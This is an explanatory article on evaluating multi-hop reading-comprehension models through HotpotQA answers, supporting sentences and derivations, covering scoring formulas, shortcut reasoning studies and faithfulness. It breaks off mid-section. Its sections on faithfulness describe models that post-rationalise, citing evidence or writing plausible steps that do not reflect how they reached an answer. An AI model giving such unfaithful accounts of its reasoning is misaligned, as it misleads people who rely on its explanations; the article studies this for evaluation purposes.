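# Evaluating a reading model's reasoning by its answers, supporting sentences and derivations

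## What is being checked when a model answers from text

Reading comprehension, in artificial intelligence, is the task of answering a question from given text. An evaluator gives a model one or more passages and a question, then compares the model's answer with one that a person supplied. A short program can make this comparison for thousands of questions, but it checks only the answer. A model may give the right name because it read the passages and connected them, or because it learned the fact in training or picked the only name in the passages that could fit. Researchers therefore also score the sentences a model cites and the reasoning it writes down, and they remove evidence to see whether the answer changes.

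Much of the task's present form comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, wrote each question about a single paragraph and highlighted its answer in the text. These highlighted spans are easier to score than freely written answers. But when Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 of the questions by hand, only 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences.

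A multi-hop question is meant to require facts from two or more passages, and each fact used is one hop. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the most widely used collections of such questions. In its opening example, the reader must name the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" was released. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the evidence is in two short paragraphs, paraphrased here sentence by sentence.

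| No. | Article | Content | Supporting fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return to Olympus | Malfunkshun, an alternative rock band, made no other album | yes |
| 2 | Return to Olympus | It came out after the band's break-up and the death in 1990 of its singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone | yes |
| 3 | Return to Olympus | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs and put them out on his own label | no |
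| 4 | Mother Love Bone | The group was a rock band, formed in Seattle in 1987 | yes |
| 5 | Mother Love Bone | It was active until 1990 | no |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | The personality and songs of its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped it to rise in the Seattle scene | yes |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of the debut album, "Apple" | yes |
| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album appeared some months later | no |

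A careful reader learns from sentence 7 that the dead member is Wood, from sentence 2 that he was the singer of "the band", and from sentence 1 what that band was called. Wood, who is not named in the question, is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one passage to the next. The supporting facts are the whole sentences that an annotator marked as needed for the answer, here 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7.

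### How Yang and colleagues built the dataset

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave crowdworkers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but most sets did not suit a sensible multi-hop question. They then used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find related paragraphs. A link in an article's first paragraph usually leads to a related subject, which can serve as the bridge between the two articles. For example, to answer when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first identify him as Thom Yorke and then find Yorke's birth date. Some pages make poor bridges. Countries have little in common with most of the pages that link to them, and few crowdworkers can write questions about the IPv4 protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore drew their bridge pages from 591 hand-picked categories.

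The sampling procedure picked a linked pair of articles about three times in four. Otherwise it picked two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, and a worker wrote a question comparing them, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Some comparison questions take a yes or no answer, which prevents a reader from answering them with only one article. Someone who reads only the Iron Maiden article can tell which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is British, but needs both articles to tell whether the two bands come from the same country.

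The worker who wrote each question also marked its supporting facts, so the marks show which sentences one person thought determined the answer, not how a model reaches it.

Yang and colleagues collected 112,779 questions and sorted them by difficulty. They put 18,089 mostly single-hop questions into the training data, along with 56,814 that their own model could already answer with high confidence. They drew the development set and the two test sets, of 7,405 questions each, from the remaining questions. "Hard" therefore means hard for a neural network of 2018, which is not quite the same as needing two hops. In a sample of 100 development and test questions, they judged that 6% needed only one paragraph and 2% had no answer in the text.

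The dataset has two settings. In the distractor setting, the model receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are gold paragraphs, from which the worker wrote the question, and eight are distractors. Yang and colleagues found the distractors by using the question as a search query, so they tend to share its vocabulary. In the full-wiki setting, the model must find its evidence among the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total. A wrong answer there may come from a failed search rather than poor reading, so the distractor setting is better for studying reasoning.

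### Scoring the answer

For answers, Yang and colleagues adopted two measures from earlier work on SQuAD. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the output equals the reference after normalisation, and otherwise 0. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. HotpotQA's evaluation script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, normalises both strings by putting them in lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and tidying the spaces. It then counts the words that the two strings share:

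precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers "the band Malfunkshun" and the reference is "malfunkshun". Normalisation removes the article and lowercases the answer, leaving "band malfunkshun". One of these two words matches the reference, so precision is 0.5. The only reference word is present, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and EM is 0.

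No reader would call that answer wrong, and the measures can make worse errors, such as scoring a hedge above a correct answer. "The member's former band was Malfunkshun" has five words after normalisation and an F1 of 0.33, while the hedge "Malfunkshun or Pearl Jam" has four and gets 0.40. Yes/no questions allow no partial credit, so "yes, they are" scores zero against "yes". The script averages these scores over all questions, so a difference in average F1 between two models may reflect how wordy they are as well as how often they are right. The script also scores the cited sentences and combines both results in a joint score.

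### Four claims about one output

Imagine that a model answers "Malfunkshun", cites sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and writes three steps: Wood was in Mother Love Bone, Wood died just before "Apple" came out, Wood had sung for Malfunkshun. An evaluator might want to establish any of four claims about this output:

- the answer is right;
- the cited text is enough to justify it;
- the stated steps are valid;
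- the model actually used those steps.

A right answer does not guarantee any of the other three. If the model wrote instead that the member who died was Stone Gossard, and that Gossard had once played in Malfunkshun, the answer would still earn full marks and the citations would still justify it, but the steps would be false. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a written line of reasoning valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, judge each step on two separate properties. A step is grounded if it is true to the question and the supplied text, and valid if it contains no error of inference. The Gossard step is ungrounded. If the model inferred from Wood's death that "Apple" must be a Malfunkshun album,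 that step would be invalid even though the steps it was drawn from were grounded.

Good citations do not show that a model used the cited text either. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers Berlin, and cites a document that supports this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may equally have produced it from memory and then found a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output would be identical in both cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) goes further and argues that input and output alone can never show which happened, so one has to look inside the model. This is plainly right for a single output, but it is too strong if it rules out experiments that change the input and observe the output, since these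 can at least show what the answer depends on.

A model can also use steps that are wrong. If the model did reason by way of Gossard, it gave an accurate account of bad reasoning, so Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to report whether the steps are valid separately from whether the model used them.

### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Evidence is sufficient if it is enough to reach the answer, and necessary if the answer cannot be reached without it. The five supporting facts of the Malfunkshun question are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. Removing sentence 1 removes the name Malfunkshun from both paragraphs, and a reader with no other information cannot answer the question. Removing sentence 6 changes almost nothing, because Wood's surname is still in sentence 7 and his full name is in sentence 2. Sentence 4 adds little to the title of its paragraph.

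People can disagree about which parts of a necessary sentence matter. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) splits sentence 1 into two facts, that the album is by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, and counts only the second as part of the reasoning. Arguably, a reader also needs the first to know which band "the band" in sentence 2 is. The R4C benchmark asks models for a derivation, a minimal set of short relational statements that justifies the answer, while HotpotQA asks for whole sentences.

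Without the entire Mother Love Bone paragraph, a strict reader can no longer confirm that anyone died just before "Apple" came out. But sentence 2 still mentions a singer, later of Mother Love Bone, who died in 1990, and few people would hesitate to name his other band. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conceptual from behavioural necessity. Evidence is conceptually necessary when the remaining text contains no sufficient path to the answer. It is behaviourally necessary for a particular model when that model answers correctly with the full text and incorrectly without the evidence. Conceptual necessity is a property of the question and its text, and it does not guarantee behavioural necessity, because a model may remember the answer or reach it by a shortcut that skips the intended reasoning.

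Both ideas also come in degrees. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that select their own supporting snippets, work with the probability m that a model gives to its predicted answer. With x for the full input and r for the snippets, they define

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without the snippets and 0.85 on the snippets alone, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better. Comprehensiveness measures the snippets as a group, so sentence 6 could belong to a set with a high score even if removing that sentence alone would make little difference.

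### Faithful and plausible explanations

Saying that a model used its stated steps is a claim about faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

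Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness from an explanation, because doing so would require knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. They also argue against using human-made reference labels to test faithfulness, because such labels describe what a model should do. Their argument seems sound, and if it is, agreement with HotpotQA's marked sentences or R4C's human derivations is evidence only of plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues say the same about agreement with the human-marked snippets in their own benchmark.

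Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Researchers have not agreed on such a measure. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. The meaning of "faithful" also varies. Lee and Hockenmaier found that many authors call a text faithful when it is consistent with its source and with the steps before it, which is closer to groundedness and validity than to whether the model used the text.

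The common checks line up with the four claims as follows.

| Check | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|
| Compare the answer with a reference, by EM or F1 | The answer is right |
| Compare cited sentences with the supporting facts | The cited text is enough, if the annotator chose well |
| Compare a derivation with human derivations | The steps are valid, so far as they resemble steps that people wrote |
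| Judge written reasoning step by step | The steps are valid |
| Remove or alter evidence and ask again | The model used the evidence, which is only part of the claim that it used its steps |
| Alter a written step and let the model go on to an answer | The model used its steps |

If a model still answers "Malfunkshun" after sentence 1 is removed, it did not need that sentence. It may still have used the sentence when it was there, since it could have read the name in the full text and relied on memory in the shortened one. A model that fails without sentence 1 evidently needed it, but may still have written down steps that played no part in its answer. To test the steps, Nwadike and colleagues propose changing one that ought to matter, for example by replacing Wood's name with Gossard's. If the answer stays the same through many such changes, the written reasoning is weak evidence of how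 the model reached it.

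## What a correct answer shows

An evaluator can test whether questions need two passages by giving them to a model that cannot combine passages. If that model still does well, a correct answer from a more capable model is weak evidence that it combined the passages. Several groups tried this on HotpotQA in 2019, soon after its release. Their models are now outdated, but evaluators still use the same questions, and current models can take the same shortcuts.

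### A reader that sees one paragraph at a time

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built such a reader from BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The reader receives the question and a single paragraph, picks out the stretch of text most likely to be the answer, and scores four possible responses: that stretch, "yes", "no" and "no answer". It repeats this for each of the ten paragraphs and takes its answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score. Because it reads each paragraph separately, it cannot follow a bridge entity from one to another.

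In the distractor setting this reader scored 67.08 F1. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 had 69.76, and HotpotQA's own baseline had 58.99. (The leaderboard uses hidden test questions and Min and colleagues used the development set, so the gap is approximate.)

Partial credit and correct guesses both raise the one-paragraph reader's score of 67.08, so it is not the percentage of questions that need only one paragraph. For example, if two paragraphs each name a city with a university, a reader that picks either city will be right half the time. The result means that a score in the high sixties was no evidence that the leaderboard systems were avoiding shortcuts, though it doesn't prove that they were taking them.

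Min and colleagues also tested people on 200 bridge questions, in which a bridge entity links the two gold paragraphs. Graduate students in language processing who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1. Others saw the eight distractors and only the gold paragraph containing the answer, and still scored 82.06.

### Why one paragraph is often enough

To explain these scores, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, looking at each one together with its distractors.

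They judged that 27% of the questions needed more than one hop. One asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. Several of the ten paragraphs describe universities, so a reader has to learn which one was Hefferline's to find the city.

Another 35% had weak distractors. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs had a government position, so a reader can find her without knowing who was in the film. Wikipedia has many such actresses, so the question might need two hops if the reader had to search all of it.

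In 26% of the questions, the evidence was redundant. The example asks for the American industrialist who founded the Kaiser Ventures corporation and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had one founder, so the reader can ignore the rest of the question, and better distractors would not change that.

Another 8% were ordinary single-hop questions, which one sentence can answer, such as when the band Poison released the album "Shut Up, Make Love". The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

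If 27% of bridge questions needed the missing paragraph, removing it should have lowered human scores by far more than five points. The two samples were different, but guessing seems the likelier explanation for the small drop, because a question that requires two hops to answer with certainty can require only one for a good guess. Min and colleagues note that a reader could do well by choosing at random between two or three answers of the right type, but they did not measure how often this works.

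Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues used automatic rules to classify 45% of them as always needing both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The one-paragraph reader scored 54.46 F1 on these, close to chance for a choice between two. Whether another 36% need both paragraphs depends on the facts. For example, if the question is whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines, learning that one of them is not is enough to answer it. The one-paragraph reader scored 56.16 on this group. It did best, at 70.54, on the 17% that can always be answered from one paragraph, such as which of Henry Roth and Robert Erskine Childers was a writer from England. But comparison questions make up only about a fifth of the development set.

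A further experiment shows how well a reader can score by relying mainly on the expected type of answer. Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word. The Corliss Archer question becomes "What government position was held", which leaves out the actress, the role and the film. The reader's score fell only from 67.08 to 52.13.

### Matching words and other cues

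A reading model can also find the answer by looking for a sentence that resembles the question. In work parallel to that of Min and colleagues, Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence separately against the question and picks the best. On HotpotQA, the chosen sentence contained the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a sentence chosen at random.

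In their example, the question asks in what city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. A model is meant to go from the family to the Oberoi Group, and from there to Delhi. But the sentence about the Oberoi Group already contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it without using the sentence about the family.

Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer because some sentences contain several plausible answers, so Chen and Durrett say their figure may be too high. The same model found the answer sentence for 88.0% of SQuAD questions, most of which need only one sentence. Reading sentences in isolation therefore seems to lower accuracy on HotpotQA, though by much less than one would expect from the dataset's design.

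Answer options can themselves provide cues to the correct answer. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine entities, drawn at random from the passages, to each correct answer. A model given only the question and the options chose correctly 68.01% of the time, compared with 70.01% for a model that was also given the passages. Carefully written options would be harder to eliminate than random ones, but anyone who builds a multiple-choice reading test should test a model without the passages before drawing conclusions from the scores.

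A question that resists one shortcut may be open to another. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, examined 50 bridge questions and found that 26 could be answered by matching a few words. They offer the Corliss Archer question as an example of a better design, because "what government position" gives a model few words to match. Min and colleagues list the same question under weak distractors. Both descriptions are correct, because the question is hard to answer by matching words but can easily be answered by looking for the only actress with a government post. An evaluator who tested only for word matching would therefore approve it.

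Current models can also reach a correct answer because they memorized it in training, which mattered less in 2019. Tao and colleagues list memorization alongside surface cues and evidence that the annotators did not mark. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the model used disconnected reasoning, in which it finds each needed fact separately without using one to select another. Researchers have a separate probe for that.

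Models often answer correctly by a shortcut or from memory. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, started with 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,417 from MuSiQue, a later multi-hop dataset. They discarded the questions that their models could answer with at least one of the required documents missing, which left only 1,312 of the 3,417.

### Trying to repair the questions

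If weak distractors let readers skip a hop, stronger ones should make that hop necessary again. To test this, Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that a word-overlap search ranked highest for each question, ran their one-paragraph reader over them, and kept the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. The new distractors overlapped with the old ones by less than a tenth. The reader's F1 score dropped from 67.08 to 46.84, and to 40.73 when the distractors also had to describe the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as a person.

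The apparent success of this repair did not last. Min and colleagues chose distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the reader. Its score on the new distractors rose to 60.10, or 58.42 with the matching types. The retrained reader still saw one paragraph at a time, so it cannot have learned to combine paragraphs and must have found other cues. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because that particular model was unprepared for the new distractors, and the questions still did not require two hops.

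Adding more distractors did not solve the problem either. With 500 retrieved paragraphs for each question, the reader scored only 39.12, but the score was low mainly because the search had often missed the gold paragraphs. When Min and colleagues added those paragraphs, the reader's score rose to 53.12.

The one-paragraph reader has been used to check whether new datasets require multi-hop reasoning. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, reports that a single-hop BERT model scores 8.7 F1 lower on the new questions than on HotpotQA, and takes this as a sign that many of them require multi-hop reasoning. They may, but a multi-hop model's answers also scored lower on the new dataset, so part of the difference could come from questions that are harder for any model. A larger drop for the one-paragraph reader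 than for the multi-hop model would be better evidence that the questions require multi-hop reasoning.

### Whether a model took the shortcut

Even when a question can be answered by matching words, a model may have followed the bridge instead. To learn which it did, an evaluator has to make the shortcut and the intended route lead to different answers.

Jiang and Bansal found a way to block a shortcut that lets a reader answer without following the intended steps. One of their questions asks what Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. The intended route goes through the father's name, Peter Schmeichel (the bridge entity), to "World's Best Goalkeeper". A reader can skip the father because only one of the ten paragraphs mentions such a vote in 1992. Jiang and Bansal therefore planted a copy of that paragraph, replacing the answer with a similar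 one, "World's Best Defender", and the bridge entity's name with an unrelated title. The copy matches the question's words as well as the original does, but it is about someone else, so the correct answer stays the same. They checked 50 of the altered examples by hand and found none in which the planted text contradicted the original answer.

A model of the same design as HotpotQA's baseline had an exact match score of 42.32. When four planted paragraphs were added for each paragraph that contained the answer, the score fell to 26.67, a net loss of more than a third of the model's correct answers.

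The wrong answers are more informative than the drop. On questions the model had answered correctly before but now got wrong, 96.3% of its new answers included text from a planted paragraph. Some errors would include planted text by chance, since the context contained several planted paragraphs, but hardly this many. The bridge entity distinguishes the real paragraph from the copies, so a model that chose a copy was not using the bridge entity to select its answer. This is good evidence that the model took the shortcut on those questions, at least when it was given the altered text.

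The answers that stayed correct are harder to interpret, because some of the questions needed only one hop. One asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* names the producers and says that the film was Kent's debut. No planted paragraph can make that shortcut fail without contradicting the correct answer.

A version of the model that was also trained to predict the supporting facts fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00. Jiang and Bansal suggest that having to find the evidence for both hops made it rely less on the shortcut.

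### Asking the sub-questions

Another way to examine a particular model is to ask it about the steps. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split bridge questions from HotpotQA into two sub-questions. The answer to the bridge sub-question is the bridge entity. The final sub-question includes that entity and has the same answer as the original question. A program generated the splits, and annotators corrected them to produce 1,000 verified examples.

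A model correctly answered 1999 when asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. When asked which film has Schwarzenegger in that role, it named *True Lies*, the subject of a distractor, instead of the correct answer, *End of Days*. When given *End of Days* and asked for the year, it again answered 1999. Tang and colleagues suggest that it found the date by looking near the words "Guns N' Roses".

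The paper tests three published systems: DFGN and CogQA, which link entities in a graph, and DecompRC, which splits a question into parts and answers each one. The table shows how often each system got the whole question right, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples, and how it answered the sub-questions in those cases. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
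|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question right | 58.1 | 63.1 | 53.2 |
| with both sub-questions right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| with only the bridge sub-question wrong | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| with only the final sub-question wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| with both sub-questions wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Failure rate, exact match | 60.4 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| Failure rate, lenient match | 48.9 | 38.4 | 38.9 |

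The failure rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the system missed at least one sub-question. For DFGN it is (17.9 + 9.7 + 7.5) / 58.1, or 60.4%.

Exact match makes these rates look worse than they should, since it rejects "1986 to 2013" when the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". Tang and colleagues therefore also counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.8, or above 0.6 when one string contained the other. The example passes because its precision of 1 and recall of 0.75 give an F1 of 0.86. With this lenient match, the failure rates drop to between 38% and 49%. The number of failures hardly changes (for DFGN, it goes from 35.1% to 34.8% of all examples), but the number of examples with all three answers right grows.

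Four later systems had similar exact-match failure rates, 37% to 42%, when calculated in the same way from a table in *GenDec* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's figures for GPT-4 on HotpotQA give about 45%. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 150 two-hop questions from HotpotQA and two similar datasets. For 28.7% of the questions, GPT-4 answered the whole question correctly but missed a sub-question, which they call "shortcut reasoning". This is a share of all the questions, so it is not directly comparable with the failure rates.

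### What a missed sub-question means

That label depends on the assumption that a model that cannot answer a sub-question did not carry out the corresponding step. Tang and colleagues' conclusion that their systems skipped the intended steps depends on the same assumption, which there are reasons to doubt.

Only some of the failures look like shortcuts. A system that found "1999" by searching near "Guns N' Roses" should also be able to answer the final sub-question, which keeps those words. If a system answers the whole question but misses the final sub-question, that looks more like sensitivity to wording. A system using a word-matching shortcut would be expected to get the bridge wrong and the final sub-question right. This pattern accounts for 30% to 34% of the three systems' correct answers by exact match, and 22% to 25% by the more lenient match.

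Even these cases might be due to unfamiliar phrasing, since the systems had trained mostly on long, compound questions. But there is some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, trained two models on both whole questions and sub-questions from another dataset. The answers were still inconsistent, and one model did slightly better on whole questions than on the first sub-questions. However, some of those sub-questions were harder than the question they came from. A model can name the country on the Niger River with the smallest calling code without being able to list every country on the river, but the sub-question required the full list.

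Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering*, attribute such failures to a model forgetting how to answer simple questions while it learns to answer complex ones. They trained a model on SQuAD, froze part of it, and added new components for HotpotQA. The resulting model answered more of the sub-questions than earlier systems did, but it also answered more whole questions, and its failure rate was 41%, against 42% for the earlier system HGN in the same table. The comparison is rough because the two systems also differ in other ways, but it offers little support for forgetting as the main cause.

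Comparing the questions a system gets right with those it gets wrong gives a better argument for shortcuts than the failure rate does. If a system reaches its answers through the bridge entity, it should identify that entity more often when its answer is right. By Tang and colleagues' exact-match counts, DFGN answered the bridge sub-question correctly for 56% of the whole questions it got right and 52% of those it got wrong. The figures are 61% and 59% for DecompRC, and 61% and 56% for CogQA. Lenient matching widens the gaps to between 7 and 11 points, which is still small, so being able to name the bridge entity made little difference to whether these systems found the answer.

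The same inference is less safe for a newer model. Meng and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, on Tang and colleagues' sub-questions after the filtering described above, and gave it only the two gold documents. With everything in English, the model missed a sub-question for about 12% of the questions it answered correctly. The lower rate may be due as much to the easier setting as to the better model. But the filter had removed the questions that a model could answer from one document, so a one-document shortcut cannot explain these failures.

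Meng and colleagues then measured how much each document contributed to the answer by deleting words and recording the change in the probability Gemma gave to the correct answer. When Gemma had failed to name the bridge entity, the document containing that entity still accounted for at least a third of the combined effect. In most of the language pairs tested, its share was higher than when Gemma had answered everything correctly. Gemma was evidently using the document even when it could not answer a direct question about it.

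A missed sub-question is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut. Removing the evidence for that step is a more direct test, and Tao and colleagues found that current models' correct answers on HotpotQA usually survive it.

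## Scoring the sentences a model cites

HotpotQA asks a model for the sentences that support its answer as well as for the answer itself. *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py* identifies each sentence by its article's title and its position in the paragraph, and compares the set that the model cited with the set that the annotator marked:

precision = cited sentences that the annotator marked / all cited sentences

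recall = cited sentences that the annotator marked / all marked sentences

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and exact match (EM) is 1 only if the set of cited sentences is identical to the set of marked ones. Order and repetition don't affect the scores, and a model gets no credit for citing an unmarked sentence next to a marked one.

For the Malfunkshun question, the annotator marked sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. If a model cites all of these except sentence 7, which a reader needs to learn who died just before the release of "Apple", its precision is 1, its recall is 4/5 and its F1 is 0.89. If another model cites all five and adds sentence 3, about Stone Gossard's record label, its precision is 5/6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.91. The scores are almost the same, although the first model omits a step of the argument and the second only adds a useless sentence. Because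 every marked sentence has equal weight, a model that omitted only sentence 6, which a reader hardly needs, would also score 0.89.

A model can also get a fair score without choosing between sentences. If it finds the two right paragraphs and cites all eight of their sentences, its F1 is 0.77. Exact match (EM) reveals this over-citation. One entry on HotpotQA's public leaderboard has a supporting-fact F1 of 64.01, about the same as the dataset's own baseline, but an EM of 1.10 against the baseline's 20.32. Citing whole paragraphs could produce this pattern.

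### The joint score

To rank systems on answers and sentences together, Yang and colleagues multiply the two precisions and the two recalls, and then take F1:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Suppose the model that left out sentence 7 answered "the band Malfunkshun", which has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its sentences have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. Joint precision is therefore 0.5, joint recall is 0.8, and joint F1 is 0.62. Joint EM is 1 only if both the answer and the sentences match exactly. The script calculates the joint score for each question before averaging, so you can't calculate a system's average joint score from its average answer and sentence scores.

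The joint score is zero if the answer shares no words with the reference answer, whatever sentences the model cited. But the formula scores the answer and the cited sentences against separate references, not against each other, so a model that had memorized the answer "Malfunkshun" in training and found the five sentences by matching words would get full marks.

Joint F1 is still in use. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which generates tasks for training AI research agents, uses it as the primary metric for a task that involves building a HotpotQA system.

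### What models and people score

The HotpotQA baseline uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence is a supporting fact. The table gives scores for the baseline, human annotators, and the top entry in the leaderboard's distractor setting, from August 2023.

| | Answer EM | Answer F1 | Support EM | Support F1 | Joint EM | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, development set | 44.44 | 58.28 | 21.95 | 66.66 | 11.56 | 40.86 |
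| Baseline, sample of 1,000 | 60.88 | 68.99 | 30.99 | 74.67 | 20.06 | 52.37 |
| Baseline, same sample, gold paragraphs only | 65.87 | 74.67 | 59.76 | 90.41 | 41.54 | 68.15 |
| Human, same sample | 83.60 | 91.40 | 61.50 | 90.04 | 52.30 | 82.55 |
| Human upper bound, same sample | 96.80 | 98.77 | 87.40 | 97.56 | 84.60 | 96.37 |
| Top leaderboard entry, test set | 72.69 | 85.04 | 66.25 | 90.09 | 50.53 | 77.54 |

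For the human scores, Yang and colleagues had at least three more crowdworkers answer each of 1,000 questions and mark its supporting facts. They scored the original worker's response against the new response that matched it best. For the upper bound, they treated each worker's response in turn as the model's and kept the best match.

People agreed less about supporting sentences than about answers. The original worker's answer exactly matched another worker's for 83.60% of the questions, but their sets of sentences matched exactly for only 61.50%. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing supporting facts may be more subjective. The F1 scores differ much less, at 91.40 for answers and 90.04 for sentences, because two people who disagree about one sentence in five still get a high F1.

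When the baseline received only the two gold paragraphs, it matched people at choosing sentences (a support F1 of 90.41 against 90.04) but trailed them by almost 17 points on answers. A fairly weak 2018 model could therefore pick out the sentences that people pick if it was given the right paragraphs. By 2023 the best system did as well with the distractors present. The comparison with people is rough because they had several references to match, but a support F1 much above 90 would probably reflect skill at predicting one annotator's choices more than better reading.

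### A sentence can hold more than one fact

Sentence 2 of the Malfunkshun example contains four facts: the album came out after the band had broken up, Andrew Wood had died of a drug overdose in 1990, he was later in Mother Love Bone, and he had been the singer of "the band". A reader needs little more than the last to get from Wood to his former band. A model that cites sentence 2 because it contains the words "Mother Love Bone" gets the same credit as one that understood Wood's role. This is a reason to ask models for derivations instead.

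Annotators also leave out sentences that the reasoning uses. Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension*, give the example of a question about the sequel to a game that U.S. Gold published in 1992. The answer is *Fade to Black*. The annotator marked a sentence that describes *Fade to Black* as an action-adventure game and another that gives U.S. Gold as the publisher of *Flashback*, but not the sentence that identifies *Fade to Black* as the sequel to *Flashback*. A model that cites all three sentences gives a complete justification but gets an F1 of 0.8. It would get an F1 of 1 if it left out the sentence that connects the two games.

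Annotators also mark sentences that aren't needed. Another question asks which author wrote the novel behind *The Stand*, a miniseries with the award-winning actor Gary Sinise. The sentence naming Stephen King is enough to answer it, but the annotator also marked one about Sinise's awards. Nishida and colleagues' model cited the King sentence and a different one about Sinise, so its F1 is 0.5 even though its citation was adequate.

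Yang and colleagues report that the supporting sentences marked in their published examples were exactly the ones they would have chosen, and they take this as a sign of high quality. The human EM of 61.50 is better evidence of how often reasonable people choose different sentences, because the published examples are few.

### A list of sentences contains no reasoning

Even a perfect citation score would not show how the sentences fit together, so a model that mistook Gossard for Wood could still get one.

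Systems can also treat the choice as a series of separate decisions. The baseline's classifier judges each sentence yes or no, and *ML-AutoResearch* describes the task as sentence classification. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) prompts a language model to score each sentence from 0 to 1 for its usefulness as a supporting fact. The model receives the sentences together, so it may well connect them before scoring them. But the scores would look the same if it had only noticed that sentence 7 mentions "Apple" and sentence 4 mentions Mother Love Bone.

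### Finding the sentences without connecting them

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, set out to measure how well a model can do with disconnected reasoning. In their example, the question is about a country that gained independence in the year the Cold War started. A good reader learns that the year was 1947 and looks for a country that became independent then. A model can instead pick the only sentence about the Cold War and, separately, the only sentence that dates a country's independence. It can then answer "India" and cite both sentences without comparing the dates.

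Trivedi and colleagues' test, the DiRe condition, works by never letting the model see all the supporting facts at once:
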